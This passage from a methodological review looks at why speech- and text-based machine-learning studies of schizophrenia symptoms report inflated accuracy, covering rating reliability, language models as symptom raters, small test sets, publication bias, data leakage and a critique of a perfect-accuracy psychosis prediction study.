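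The PANSS item for conceptual disorganisation gives a single score for tangentiality, derailment, incoherence and illogical reasoning. Two patients who both score 4 may talk quite differently, and researchers can't tell from the scores which of these signs a model trained on them has learned to detect.

The total score has the same problem on a larger scale. *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis of the measurement properties* (Geck, Roithmeier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 publications on PANSS. The items did not fall into the three original subscales in any of the 111 statistical tests of its structure, and most analyses pointed to five groups instead. The negative subscale also leaves out two of the five recognised negative symptoms, loss of motivation and loss of pleasure, so a model that estimates this subscale well provides little information about either.

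Geck and colleagues found PANSS reliable and sensitive to change, which matters most in drug trials. Its developers did not design it for diagnosis.

### Why a diagnosis label cannot show that a model detects a symptom

Suppose a classifier separates patients from controls by pause length. Patients with schizophrenia may pause because they have lost their train of thought, but they also differ from controls in other ways, such as medication and education in the Slovene study. Antipsychotics can cause stiffness and slowness that look like negative symptoms. Distress or depression can also change how people speak, as in the Russian patients with depression in the benchmark of 51 language measures. The classifier could be using any of these differences, and its accuracy would not show which.

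Statistical adjustment only partly solves this. Tang, Spilka and colleagues (2025), in *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms*, did not adjust for education because psychosis often interrupts it, so adjusting would remove part of the illness's effect. They also did not try to separate out the effects of medication, since both the drugs and the doses changed during the study. Two earlier studies they cite reached different conclusions about medication. One found that drugs that strongly block dopamine receptors were associated with changes in the amount and timing of speech. The other found that the link between dose and speech came mainly from sicker patients taking higher doses.

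Symptom ratings within the patient group give better evidence than diagnostic labels, because everyone in the comparison is ill. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that earlier studies of pauses mostly compared diagnostic groups and did not check whether pauses followed the severity of thought disorder. In its three datasets, pause features alone predicted clinicians' ratings of thought disorder. This is direct evidence about the symptom, though the patients with the worst thought disorder may also have been on the highest doses of medication.

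Tang and colleagues followed 66 patients over time, recording 160 sessions soon after admission to hospital, at discharge, and three and six months later. Schooling hardly changes in six months, so it can't explain changes in a patient's speech over that time. The average TLC total fell from 22.0 at admission to 12.7 at six months, although only 18 patients came back for the last session.

A single score summarising 357 speech features was related to thought disorder, negative symptoms and positive symptoms, but no individual feature was significantly related to positive symptoms after correction for multiple testing. The team suspected this was because the positive score summed six different BPRS items, including hostility, suspiciousness and hallucinations. When they analysed three of the items separately, suspiciousness was associated with fewer nouns, and hallucinations with larger jumps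 in meaning. They ran this analysis only after finding no individual feature related to the total, so the results need to be tested in new patients.

### What fine labels cost

Drug trials restrict who may rate the PANSS. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes a certification scheme for psychiatrists, psychologists with a doctorate, and psychologists with a master's degree and a year of relevant experience. Candidates complete a tutorial, rate a filmed interview and must reach 0.80 agreement with an expert panel. The manual costs about $96, and 25 rating forms cost another $91. Geck and colleagues consider the scale barely usable in ordinary practice because the interview takes so long. Shorter versions exist, including a six-item one described in *Inter-Rater Reliability of PANSS-6 Schizophrenia Severity Ratings* (Kølbæk, Bech and colleagues, 2018).

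Fine-grained labels also divide a small sample into very small groups. The median speech dataset has about 30 patients. If they were spread evenly over the seven levels of a PANSS item, each level would have about four patients, but real ratings cluster at the low end of the scale, which leaves fewer at the higher levels. If one patient in ten has a particular symptom, a dataset of this size contains about three patients with it.

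Larger datasets also have few examples of rare symptoms. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) used 678 interview transcripts from 373 people, with ratings for 15 symptoms. None of the passages on strange tastes showed the symptom at a level that counted, and only two of those on strange bodily sensations did. That is too few to measure how well a model detects either symptom.

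Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, used 2,000 notes from a Colombian psychiatric hospital, in which two clinicians had marked 136 symptoms and related concepts. A random split could have left the rarest concepts out of the test set, so the team chose a test set with at least a fifth of the examples of each eligible concept. They still report results for only 109 of the 136 concepts.

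### How well raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the percentage of cases in which they give the same answer, but that percentage can be high by chance when nearly all cases fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Jackson, Patel and colleagues (2017), in *Natural language processing to extract symptoms of severe mental illness*, had two people label the same sentences from clinical notes. On insomnia the two agreed 93 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.69 because they would have agreed about 77 percent of the time by chance.

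For numerical scores, researchers usually measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from the raters.

Two studies tested agreement on individual symptoms. For *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) filmed an actor playing patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. They asked 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, to mark each of 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. For *Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries*, Chen, Tauscher and colleagues (2026) had two clinical psychologists read 136 diary entries that people with at least moderate persecutory ideas had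 spoken into their phones. The psychologists marked any delusion, the feelings that came with it and what the person did about it.

| What the raters judged | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PANSS positive subscale | Geck and colleagues, pooled studies | correlation 0.89 |
| PANSS total | Geck and colleagues, pooled studies | correlation 0.81 |
| PANSS negative subscale | Geck and colleagues, pooled studies | correlation 0.79 |
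| Whether a note records a symptom | Jackson and colleagues, average of 15 symptoms | kappa 0.83 |
| 100 symptoms in acted interviews | Lenz and colleagues | 65% of paired answers |
| Whether a diary entry contains a delusion | Chen, Tauscher and colleagues | 62% |
| How strong the emotion in the entry is | Chen, Tauscher and colleagues | 29% |

The different measures of agreement can't be ranked against each other, but the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is probably real. Trained raters who follow written descriptions agree well, and so do people who only need to see whether a doctor wrote down a symptom. Agreement drops when raters have to decide from a short passage whether a belief is delusional, since someone who says that the neighbours are watching them may be right.

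Clinicians in Lenz and colleagues' study also matched the expert panel less often on the schizophrenia interview (58 percent) than on the mania (68 percent) or depression (79 percent) interview. The study used only one interview per condition, so schizophrenia may not be harder to rate in general.

Published agreement figures can also overstate how well raters agree in daily use. *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis* reports an ICC of 0.92 for the PANSS total, with a confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.95, but this comes from three jointly rated interviews, too few to support so narrow an interval. *Are informants required to obtain valid ratings* reports 0.85 for four certified raters, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.95. Raters who score the same filmed interview also hear the same answers. If each rater interviewed the patient separately,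 the answers might differ, and agreement would probably be lower.

### What rating errors do to a model's score

Suppose that 10 percent of the patient-or-control labels in a test set are wrong, at random, and that a classifier correctly classifies 85 percent of people. Out of 100 people, 90 have the correct label, and the classifier matches 85 percent of those labels, or 76.5. The other ten have the wrong label, which the classifier matches only when it is also wrong, and that happens for 15 percent of them, or 1.5 people. The measured accuracy is therefore 78 percent.

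If a fraction e of the test labels is wrong, a classifier with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 10 percent of the test labels wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 90 percent, so a reported 95 percent would be a warning sign. Wrong labels in the training data would also make the classifier worse.

Errors in the labels may not be random. If psychiatrists tend to miss the illness in patients who speak fluently, a model that relies on fluency will make the same mistakes and appear more accurate than it is.

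When the label is a symptom score, the reliability of the rating limits how strongly a model's estimates can correlate with it. That correlation equals the model's correlation with the true severity multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.7, the square root is 0.84, and even a perfect measure of the symptom can't be expected to correlate with the ratings above 0.84. A model with a true correlation of 0.60 would show about 0.50.

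A second rater makes the labels more reliable. If two people rate every patient independently, and each person's ratings have a reliability of 0.7, the average of their ratings has a reliability of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7, or 0.82, and the ceiling on a model's correlation with the labels rises to 0.91. A small team has to weigh this gain against using the same hours to recruit more patients.

Rating error doesn't explain most weak results, though. The best simple measure in the Russian data that Stein and colleagues analysed correlated at −0.35 with the PANSS total. If the reliability of the total is 0.81, as in the pooled studies, correcting for rating error changes the correlation only to −0.39.

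### Symptoms in clinical notes

By 2017, researchers in south London had started to extract individual symptoms from text on a large scale. In the CRIS-CODE project, Jackson and colleagues used de-identified records from a mental health trust that serves 1.2 million people. Psychiatrists chose 50 symptoms and the keywords doctors use for them. Annotators then labelled 37,211 sentences containing a keyword by whether each stated that the patient had the symptom. "The patient had poverty of speech" counted, but sentences that ruled out the symptom or only mentioned checking for it did not.

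The team trained a separate classifier for nearly every symptom, using the surrounding words and rules for spotting negation. The results were usable for 46 of the 50 symptoms, with a median F1 of 0.88. The team dropped low mood, poor motivation, loosening of associations and stereotypy (repetitive movement), probably because staff use some of the keywords in many other senses. For example, a nurse may write about a patient's motivation without meaning a symptom.

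The labels record what a clinician wrote, which may differ from what the patient experienced. The psychiatrists looked for clinical terms such as "hallucination", not descriptions of the experience, so they wouldn't count a note that says only that someone hears voices. This choice made the labels consistent, but models trained on them can't learn what the clinician missed or left out.

Jackson and colleagues then ran the models on discharge summaries. They found at least one symptom for 87 percent of patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder, and for 60 percent of patients with other diagnoses, such as depression or personality disorder. Paranoia and hallucinations were among the most common symptoms in both groups. The team hadn't tested the models on the second group, so some of the symptoms found there may be false positives. Still, the result fits the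 clinical view that the same symptoms occur across different diagnoses. If that view is right, a diagnosis is a poor stand-in for any one symptom.

The project has continued to grow. *Investigating the relationship between thought interference, somatic passivity and outcomes* reports more than 90 algorithms for the London records, 60 of them for individual symptoms, and adds four for rarer experiences, such as the belief that someone is putting thoughts into one's head.

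Newer language models can attempt the same task without training on labelled notes. Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested 11 of them on the Colombian notes. With only an instruction, the models' average F1 scores across concepts ranged from 0.2 to 0.6. Five examples in the prompt raised the best result to 0.74. Training on the clinicians' labels brought all 11 to between 0.75 and 0.86. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may need fewer examples, but researchers would still need expert labels to measure how well they work.

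### Language models as raters of speech

Four teams have used language models to score symptoms from what people say, without training them on rated speech. If this works, small datasets are less of a problem, because researchers need the ratings only for testing.

Chen, Tauscher and colleagues ran three models on the 122 diary entries in their test set and took the majority answer. This answer had an F1 of 0.87 for whether an entry contained a delusion and 0.78 for the type of delusion. When given only the category names, the models reported too many delusions, and between 40 and 48 percent of the types they assigned were wrong. Adding definitions, exclusion rules and examples reduced that error rate to between 25 and 33 percent but made the models worse at identifying feelings. Letting the models debate their disagreements also lowered accuracy, because they adopted each other's answers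 too soon. The team left the strength of emotion out of the evaluation because the psychologists had agreed on it too rarely to provide a reliable reference.

Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, asked OpenAI's o3-mini to fill in the 24-item BPRS from interviews with people at clinical high risk. On semi-structured interviews, the ICC between the model's scores and the clinicians' was 0.73. They compared this with an ICC of 0.70 between human raters in a 1993 study by Hafkenscheid, and concluded that the model approaches human reliability.

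The comparison is weaker than it looks. The ICC of 0.73 is for the average of several ratings, and this form is always higher than the form for one rating. Converted to a single rating, it becomes about 0.57, close to the plain correlation of 0.58 reported in the same study. It is not known which form Hafkenscheid used.

The other measure, the share of items on which two ratings differ by at most one point, is too easy to score well on. The average total was 38 over 24 items, or 1.6 per item, so answering "2" every time would be within a point of every rating from 1 to 3. On free-form interviews this measure rose from 0.84 to 0.88, while the ICC fell to 0.42 and the model underestimated the average total by ten points. Among the 153 people with repeated visits, copying the previous visit's score was more accurate than the model's estimate from the new transcript alone. The model did better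 only when it also received the earlier score.

Zhu and colleagues used interviews from the same research programme, so their results aren't fully independent of these. Their best models agreed with researchers' severity ratings to a similar degree, with ICCs of 0.74 to 0.77 across all 15 symptoms, but agreement varied widely between symptoms. For one of these models, the ICC was 0.86 for hearing things and 0.20 for the belief that someone is secretly in love with the speaker. Experts examined the 15 cases where that model's ratings differed most from the researchers'. In about half, the model had rated ordinary experiences, such as mistrust after being badly treated, as symptoms.

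Some symptoms can't be rated from a transcript. Lenz and colleagues gave ten language models the text of the acted interviews, while the clinicians watched the films. The best model, GPT-5.1, matched the expert panel on 72 percent of the items, compared with 68 percent for the average clinician. But nine of the 100 items, such as blunted facial expression and mannerisms, depend on watching the patient, and the model got none of these right in the schizophrenia interview.

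### Labels that people give themselves

Clinicians' time limits how much data can be labeled, so some researchers have looked for labels that don't need a clinician. A common one is self-disclosure. If someone writes online that they have schizophrenia, the researcher labels the account "patient" and collects everything else the person has posted. Proxy labels like this can produce very large datasets. Puspo and colleagues list a set of 267,964 forum posts on depression, bipolar disorder and suicide with self-disclosed labels, though none of the self-disclosed sets they found covers schizophrenia.

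Nobody checks these labels, and a person may be wrong about the diagnosis or may have received it years ago. The comparison group may include people who have the illness but don't mention it. People who discuss a diagnosis in public also differ from those who hide it or are too unwell to post. Because the people who discuss it write about doctors, drugs and symptoms, a model may learn to recognise the topic instead of the illness.

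In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained models on three kinds of proxy label and then applied them to the posts of people whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia. The models had done well on held-out data with the same kind of label, but they did poorly on the patients. The team attributed this to biased samples and also doubted whether the proxies measured the illness.

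## Why do small studies report high accuracy?

In psychiatric brain imaging, the largest studies tend to report the lowest accuracy, even though a model that learns from more patients should make fewer mistakes. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted accuracy against sample size for published studies that used brain anatomy to distinguish people with schizophrenia from controls. Studies with up to about 60 people per group reached about 90 percent, while the best of those with more than 150 per group were below 70 percent.

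Depression research has the same problem. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression from the brain scans of 2,240 people. Accuracy on a large separate test set was between 60 and 65 percent, although smaller studies had often reported 80 percent or more.

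Published imaging studies with smaller samples tend to report higher accuracy. Flint and colleagues cite an analysis by Neuhaus and Popescu, who found a correlation of −0.34 between sample size and accuracy for schizophrenia. Vieira, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis*, found −0.41 for established schizophrenia and −0.59 for a first episode of psychosis. The first-episode figure excludes one outlier with a relatively large sample and 85 percent accuracy, which would have weakened the correlation.

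Studies that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) fit this pattern less well. In *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.02 between sample size and accuracy across 22 such studies of schizophrenia. With so few studies, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.40 and 0.44, so this result is compatible with −0.34. Across all the disorders they reviewed, the correlation was −0.32, mostly because of the autism studies.

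Sample size is only loosely related to reported accuracy. *Brain disease research based on functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (Teng, Mi and colleagues, 2023) lists five newer schizophrenia studies. The largest, with 386 people, reported the lowest accuracy (72 percent), and the next largest, with 345, reported the highest (88 percent).

All of these studies used brain scans. Speech datasets are usually even smaller, and the same factors that inflate results in small imaging studies can inflate results in speech studies.

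### Chance in a small test set

Suppose a model would classify 65 percent of all patients and controls correctly, and a team tests it on 40 people. The expected result is 26 correct answers. A team that happens to recruit a few easy cases may get 30, and a less lucky team may get 22. Schnack and Kahn give the usual formula for the standard deviation of the measured accuracy:

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N)

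If the true accuracy is 65 percent and the test includes N = 40 people, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 7.5 percentage points. In about 95 percent of such studies, the measured accuracy should be within two standard deviations of the true value, or between roughly 50 and 80 percent.

| People in the test | Standard deviation | Range for about 95 percent of studies | Expected best result among 20 studies |
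|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.7 points | 44 to 86 percent | 84 percent |
| 40 | 7.5 points | 50 to 80 percent | 79 percent |
| 100 | 4.8 points | 56 to 74 percent | 74 percent |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 60 to 70 percent | 69 percent |

Flint and colleagues ran the same kind of test with real scans. A standard linear classifier reached 61 percent accuracy on the full set of 934 people with depression and 934 controls from the competition data. To imitate small studies, they drew 1,000 random samples at every size from 4 to 150. Within each sample they trained on everyone but one person and tested on that person, as the Slovene speech study did. Accuracy ranged from 10 to 95 percent with 20 people, and still ranged from 35 to 81 percent with 100.

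A small study has a small training set and a small test set, so the team varied the two sizes separately. Classifiers trained on 20 people and tested on 300 were between 32 and 69 percent accurate, so none would have looked impressive. A classifier trained on 1,254 people and tested on groups of 20 scored between 35 and 95 percent. Most of the misleading high scores therefore came from small test sets. Testing a model on many new people can still give a trustworthy estimate of its accuracy, even if it was trained on few patients.

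Training on more than 30 people did not improve the classifier further. However, it could learn only a simple rule, and Flint and colleagues expect more complex models to benefit from more data.

They also repeated the experiment with a program that guessed without using the scans. Its scores varied with sample size in the same way, so the cause can't be anything particular to depression, the scanners or the patients.

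The formula probably underestimates how much accuracy varies when a study trains and tests within one small sample. For 20 people and a true accuracy of 61 percent, the formula gives a standard deviation of 11 points, but Flint and colleagues measured 15, presumably because each sample also produced a different classifier. The margin of error for the Slovene result of 82 percent on 126 people is therefore at least as wide as 75 to 88 percent.

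### What gets published

Chance alone would make small studies underestimate accuracy about as often as they overestimate it. But readers mostly see the overestimates if researchers don't write up disappointing results, or if journals reject them.

Suppose 20 teams each test a model with a true accuracy of 65 percent on 40 people. The best result should be about 79 percent, and there is a 46 percent chance that at least one team gets 80 percent or more. If only the team with the best result publishes, readers see one promising model and don't learn about the other 19 tests. If each team tested 400 people instead, the best result would be about 69 percent.

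A milder filter also inflates reported accuracy. If teams publish only when they reach 70 percent, 31 percent of the 40-person studies will appear, with an average accuracy of about 73.5 percent. Only about 2 percent of the 400-person studies would reach 70 percent, but a team that has paid for 400 scans is more likely to publish whatever it finds.

Vieira and colleagues checked for selective publication with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its sample size. Without selection, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In the published studies of brain anatomy in schizophrenia and first-episode psychosis, the scatter was skewed towards high accuracy (p = 0.013). An earlier meta-analysis by Kambeitz and colleagues had found no such asymmetry, but it pooled anatomical scans with other types of scan.

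A lopsided funnel plot can't prove that researchers withheld results, because the plot will also be lopsided if small samples contain patients who are easier to classify. Direct evidence would require a list of studies that teams started but never reported.

### Trying many models and features

A single team can also get a lucky result by analysing the same people in many ways and reporting the best accuracy. Vieira and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on three sets of brain measurements in each of five datasets from China, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands, with 956 people in total. Most of the 60 accuracies were between 50 and 65 percent. The two highest, just over 70 percent, came from a deep network that used the volume and thickness of brain regions, but the same combination scored between 55 and 62 percent in the other three datasets. A team that had only the Chinese data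 and tried the same 12 combinations could have published 70 percent in good faith.

The team chose each classifier's settings by running a second cross-validation inside the training data, so the test participants had no influence on the choice. This method, called nested cross-validation, prevents one common error, but a researcher can still run 12 nested analyses and report only the best one.

Using many features with few patients can cause a related problem called overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in the training data that don't occur in other people. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, a response to Chekroud and colleagues, whose models, trained on roughly 1,500 patients, had failed to predict which patients in other drug trials would improve. Chekroud and colleagues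 suggested that the trials were too different from each other. Hieronymus and colleagues suspected that the models had too many predictors, since one used 217 and another 137.

They obtained data from 18 placebo-controlled trials of the antipsychotics risperidone and paliperidone, including 4,634 patients with a rating after about four weeks. They trained models to predict remission, defined as no more than mild scores on eight core PANSS items, which about 35 percent of the patients achieved. The models used 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items at the start of treatment, age, sex, and whether the patient got a drug or a placebo. They then added 184 or 104 columns of random numbers to match the total numbers of predictors in the earlier study.

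With 1,032 to 1,414 training patients, the random columns lowered the average balanced accuracy of one type of model from 0.61 to 0.53 and that of another from 0.58 to 0.54. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing scores 0.5. About nine of 184 random columns would appear related to remission by chance at the 5 percent significance level. A model that gives weight to these columns makes worse predictions for new patients.

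More training data did help. When the team combined five algorithms and used only the 33 predictors, balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 with 384 training patients to 0.63 with 4,384. On 1,508 patients from three other trials, it rose from 0.63 to 0.68. In the Maryland speech study, *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention*, the correlation between the model's and clinicians' rankings of sessions by severity fell from 0.68 with all the data to 0.64 with 70 percent of it. More data improves a model when everything else stays the same, so the higher accuracy reported in small studies comes from other differences between small and large studies.

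The remission study also has weaknesses. The team picked the 33 predictors because they had shown promise in previous and preliminary analyses, and some of that evidence may have come from the same trials. The models may also have learned little more than that patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to reach it.

In simulated data, Hieronymus and colleagues found that strong predictors are easy to detect. With 400 patients and ten strong predictors mixed with 90 useless ones, the better of two methods achieved between 79 and 100 percent of the highest possible accuracy, depending on how strong the predictors were. When the predictors were very weak, it achieved only 41 percent, even with 1,600 patients. They conclude that the data usually collected in drug trials probably contain no strong, simple predictors of who will improve, because researchers would have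 found them by now.

This conclusion applies to treatment outcomes. Diagnosis from speech may be easier, since patients and controls can differ a lot in something as simple as how fast they speak. But speech studies usually have far fewer people per predictor. Chekroud and colleagues had about five to seven patients for each of their 217 predictors, while the Slovene study had about two people for each of its 60.

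### Leakage

Leakage often occurs when researchers choose features. Suppose a team has 20 patients, 20 controls and 1,000 features that are pure noise. It compares the two groups on every feature, keeps the ones that differ most, and only then starts cross-validation. By chance, about 50 features will differ at the 5 percent level, and the best one alone will classify about 70 percent of these 40 people correctly. Cross-validation can't reveal the mistake, because the team has already used the test participants' data to choose the features. In a sample of 400 people, the best noise feature would classify only about 57 percent correctly, so the same error inflates accuracy far more in a small study.

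The remedy is to choose the features again in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training data. Quaak and colleagues found several studies in which the features had been chosen using the whole sample, and others whose descriptions left this unclear.

They suspected this kind of leakage behind the two highest accuracies in their review, 98 and 99.3 percent. Both came from one research group, which used data from 144 people in a public collection called COBRE. The group had split brain activity into separate networks, inspected them and discarded some as noise, apparently before setting aside the test data. Other deep-learning studies of schizophrenia patients in the same collection reached accuracies between 82.8 and 92 percent.

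The reviewers couldn't confirm the leak, and it may not fully explain the high accuracy. In the study with 99.3 percent accuracy, a standard classifier using the same features reached only 77.8 percent, although leaked features should have helped it too.

Quaak and colleagues still didn't find the expected trend after excluding nine studies of autism or schizophrenia that had possible leakage or weak testing. The correlation between sample size and accuracy for schizophrenia was 0.15, again close to zero.

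Information about test patients can also leak into a model through its settings. Hieronymus and colleagues tuned their combined model on all 18 trials and then drew test patients from the same trials, so those patients slightly influenced the model. The model scored higher on the three additional trials, which were not used for tuning or training. This suggests that the leak did little to inflate the test score.

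### 140 sessions from 39 people

A team that records each person several times can also underestimate its margin of error. The University of Maryland subset behind *Speech-Based Prioritization for Schizophrenia Intervention* has 140 interview sessions from 39 people, or about 3.6 sessions each. If a person's sessions all sounded the same, the extra ones would add nothing, and the sample would be worth 39 sessions. If they were no more alike than sessions from different people, it would be worth 140. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

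effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of sessions per person, and r is the correlation between sessions from the same person. If we assume r is 0.8, the 140 sessions carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. A measured accuracy of 65 percent would then have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Treating all 140 sessions as independent would give a margin of only 8 points.

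The Maryland model compares two sessions and predicts which one has the higher total BPRS score. The 140 sessions can form up to 9,730 pairs, but they come from only 39 people. Sixteen of them are healthy controls, who presumably have the lowest scores. Part of the model's success may therefore come from telling patients and controls apart, which is easier than ranking patients by severity.

The team used three-fold cross-validation, with patients and controls of varying severity in every fold, and described the test sessions as "unseen". It did not say whether all of a person's sessions stayed in the same fold, so the training data may have included other sessions from some of the test speakers. The researchers may well have kept each person's sessions together, and the paper gives no evidence of a mistake.

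Premananth and Espy-Wilson (2025), in *Quantifying Articulatory Coordination as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia*, used the same 39 people in a way that avoids this problem. They estimated how each speaker coordinates movements of the lips and tongue, and averaged the results for each person. They didn't train a diagnostic classifier, so they didn't need to split people into training and test sets. Thirteen of the 23 patients showed more complex coordination than the average control, and ten showed simpler coordination. They judged the link between coordination and symptom severity from plots and gave no correlation coefficient. Because the two Maryland papers share participants, any agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

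### Patients who resemble each other

Schnack and Kahn propose that small studies can reach higher accuracy without luck or mistakes because their patients are more alike. A small study can recruit only patients of similar age and length of illness who live near the hospital, but a study that needs hundreds of patients has to relax those rules. If schizophrenia affects the brain differently in different patients, a model for a varied group has to rely on signs that fit everyone moderately well, which lowers its accuracy.

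Their argument starts from the number a classifier computes for each person before it applies a cut-off. They call the distance between the patients' average and the controls' average Δy, and the spread within each group σ. The effect size is d = Δy / σ. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An effect size of 0.8, which psychologists usually call large, gives only 66 percent accuracy. An effect size of 2 gives 84 percent.

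If the patients form two equally large subgroups that share only a fraction f of the telltale features, the effect size d of a model trained on everyone is multiplied by √((1 + f) / 2). If d was 2 and the subgroups share half of their features, d falls to 1.73 and accuracy to 81 percent. If they share none, accuracy falls to 76 percent. By the same reasoning, four subgroups with no shared features would halve the effect size and reduce accuracy to 69 percent.

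Schnack and Kahn drew a curve based on this idea through the published results, and it follows the fall in the highest accuracies fairly well. They chose its values by eye and present it as a description, not a statistical fit. The curve makes the extreme assumption that every 50 additional people bring in a new subgroup that shares no features with the others. They estimated the overlap between training and test samples in three published studies at about 0.6 for the smaller studies and 0.95 for a large one. If every pair of subgroups shared 0.6 of their features, the formula would give an accuracy above 78 percent however many subgroups were added. Variety among patients therefore probably explains only part of a drop from 90 percent to below 70.

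Research on Alzheimer's disease gives the idea some support. Accuracy stays high even in large studies of the disease, and Schnack and Kahn attribute this to its more precise definition. In mild cognitive impairment, which is defined less precisely, accuracy falls as samples grow.

The first-episode data fit this explanation less well. Vieira and colleagues analysed five datasets, each from one place and limited to people in a first episode of psychosis, so the patients should have been fairly alike. Accuracy was still only about 70 percent at best, and the smallest dataset, with 142 people, generally had the lowest accuracy. The team notes that the five samples were too close in size to show a trend.

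Flint and colleagues drew every sample at random from the same pool and still got accuracies of up to 95 percent, so they argue that patient similarity can't explain their results. They are right that chance alone can produce such scores, but their experiment can't show how much similarity matters in practice, because random draws remove the local recruitment that would make a real small study's patients similar.

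A score that is high by chance overstates the model's accuracy even for the kind of patients the team studied, and repeating the study with similar patients would probably give a lower one. A score from a very uniform sample may be correct for those patients, but the model will do worse on people whose illness takes another form.

### A perfect score from 34 people

*Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues, 2015) reported 100 percent accuracy in predicting who would later develop psychosis, which is very hard to do. The researchers interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 who were at clinical high risk, each for about an hour, and followed them for up to two and a half years, during which five developed psychosis.

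The team described each transcript with three features: the lowest similarity in meaning between two neighbouring phrases, the frequency of words such as "which" and "whatever", and the length of the longest phrase. These features place each participant at a point in three-dimensional space. The classifier fits a convex hull, the tightest flat-sided shape, around the points of the people who stayed well. It predicts that a new person will stay well if their point falls inside the hull and will develop psychosis otherwise.

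Reviewers disagree with the original paper about how the team tested the classifier. The paper's abstract and methods section both describe leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the team removes one person, builds the hull from the rest, and checks where the missing person falls. But in *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health*, Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) write that the team tested the classifier on its training data, without cross-validation.

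Some of the 29 people who stayed well must sit at the corners of the hull. When the team leaves one of them out, the hull shrinks and that person's point falls outside it, so the classifier wrongly predicts psychosis. A three-dimensional hull has at least four corners, so the paper's leave-one-out procedure must misclassify at least four people, and its accuracy can't exceed 30 out of 34, or 88 percent, unless some participants had identical values on all three features.

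The real accuracy would probably be much lower. If the three features followed bell curves, a hull around 29 points would have about 14 corners on average. About 14 people who stayed well would then wrongly count as future patients, and accuracy would be near 59 percent, compared with 85 percent from predicting that nobody will develop psychosis.

The 100 percent accuracy must therefore refer to the hull around all 29 people who stayed well, which contains none of the five who became ill. *Who Will Develop Psychosis?*, Columbia University Medical Center's announcement of the study, gives this reason for the perfect score. The reviewers are right about the 100 percent figure, although they don't mention that the paper describes a cross-validation.

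One part of the result, the sensitivity of 100 percent, would be the same in a leave-one-out test. The team built the hull only from people who stayed well, so removing a person who became ill doesn't change it, and all five future patients would still fall outside it. But five out of five is weak evidence, compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 48 percent.

The choice of features may also have raised the reported accuracy. The team computed several measures of coherence and the frequency of every part of speech, then kept the coherence measure that "best contributed" to the classification. They don't report repeating this choice for each left-out person. If they chose the features using all 34 outcomes, information about the test cases leaked into the model.

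In one check against chance, the team randomly chose five of the people who had stayed well and labelled them as future patients. The probability that all five fell outside the hull around the other 24 was below 5 percent. As the team describes it, this check used the three features it had already chosen, so it does not account for luck in choosing them.

The comparison with clinicians was also uneven. The team's best classifier based on clinical ratings reached 79 percent accuracy, below the 85 percent from simply predicting that everyone would stay well.

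The study had five cases of psychosis and three features, or 1.67 cases per feature, which Sellier Silva and colleagues consider a high risk for overfitting. They raise similar doubts about a study by Agurto and colleagues, which reported AUC values between 0.87 and 0.99 in 32 high-risk people, five of whom became ill. They report that Agurto and colleagues' study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.75.

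Later work with larger samples gave lower scores. The review *Machine Learning and Non-Affective Psychosis* reports that one study reached 83 percent accuracy on its training data.

Yet Sellier Silva and colleagues gave Bedi and colleagues' study eight points out of eight for low risk of bias, the best score in their review. The scale they used covers how researchers select participants, follow them up and assess the outcome, but has no item on how researchers test a model.

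## How does the choice of dataset change a reported result?

Two teams can recruit the same number of people, run the same program without data leakage, and still report different accuracies for reasons other than chance. Their participants may have talked about different things, for different lengths of time or in different rooms, and their patients may differ from the controls in ways other than the illness. The effect is easiest to see when researchers apply identical measures to two datasets, as Stein and colleagues did.

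Researchers screened more than 125 language measures from 62 papers and theses and kept 51. They then computed all 51 on German recordings from a Berlin hospital and on Russian recordings from a mental health centre in Moscow.

| | German data | Russian data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and controls | 59 and 20 | 31 and 30 |
| Women among the patients | 41% | 81% |
| Patients' average age | 39.5 | 27.1 |
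| Patients' average PANSS total | 57.3 | 69.8 |
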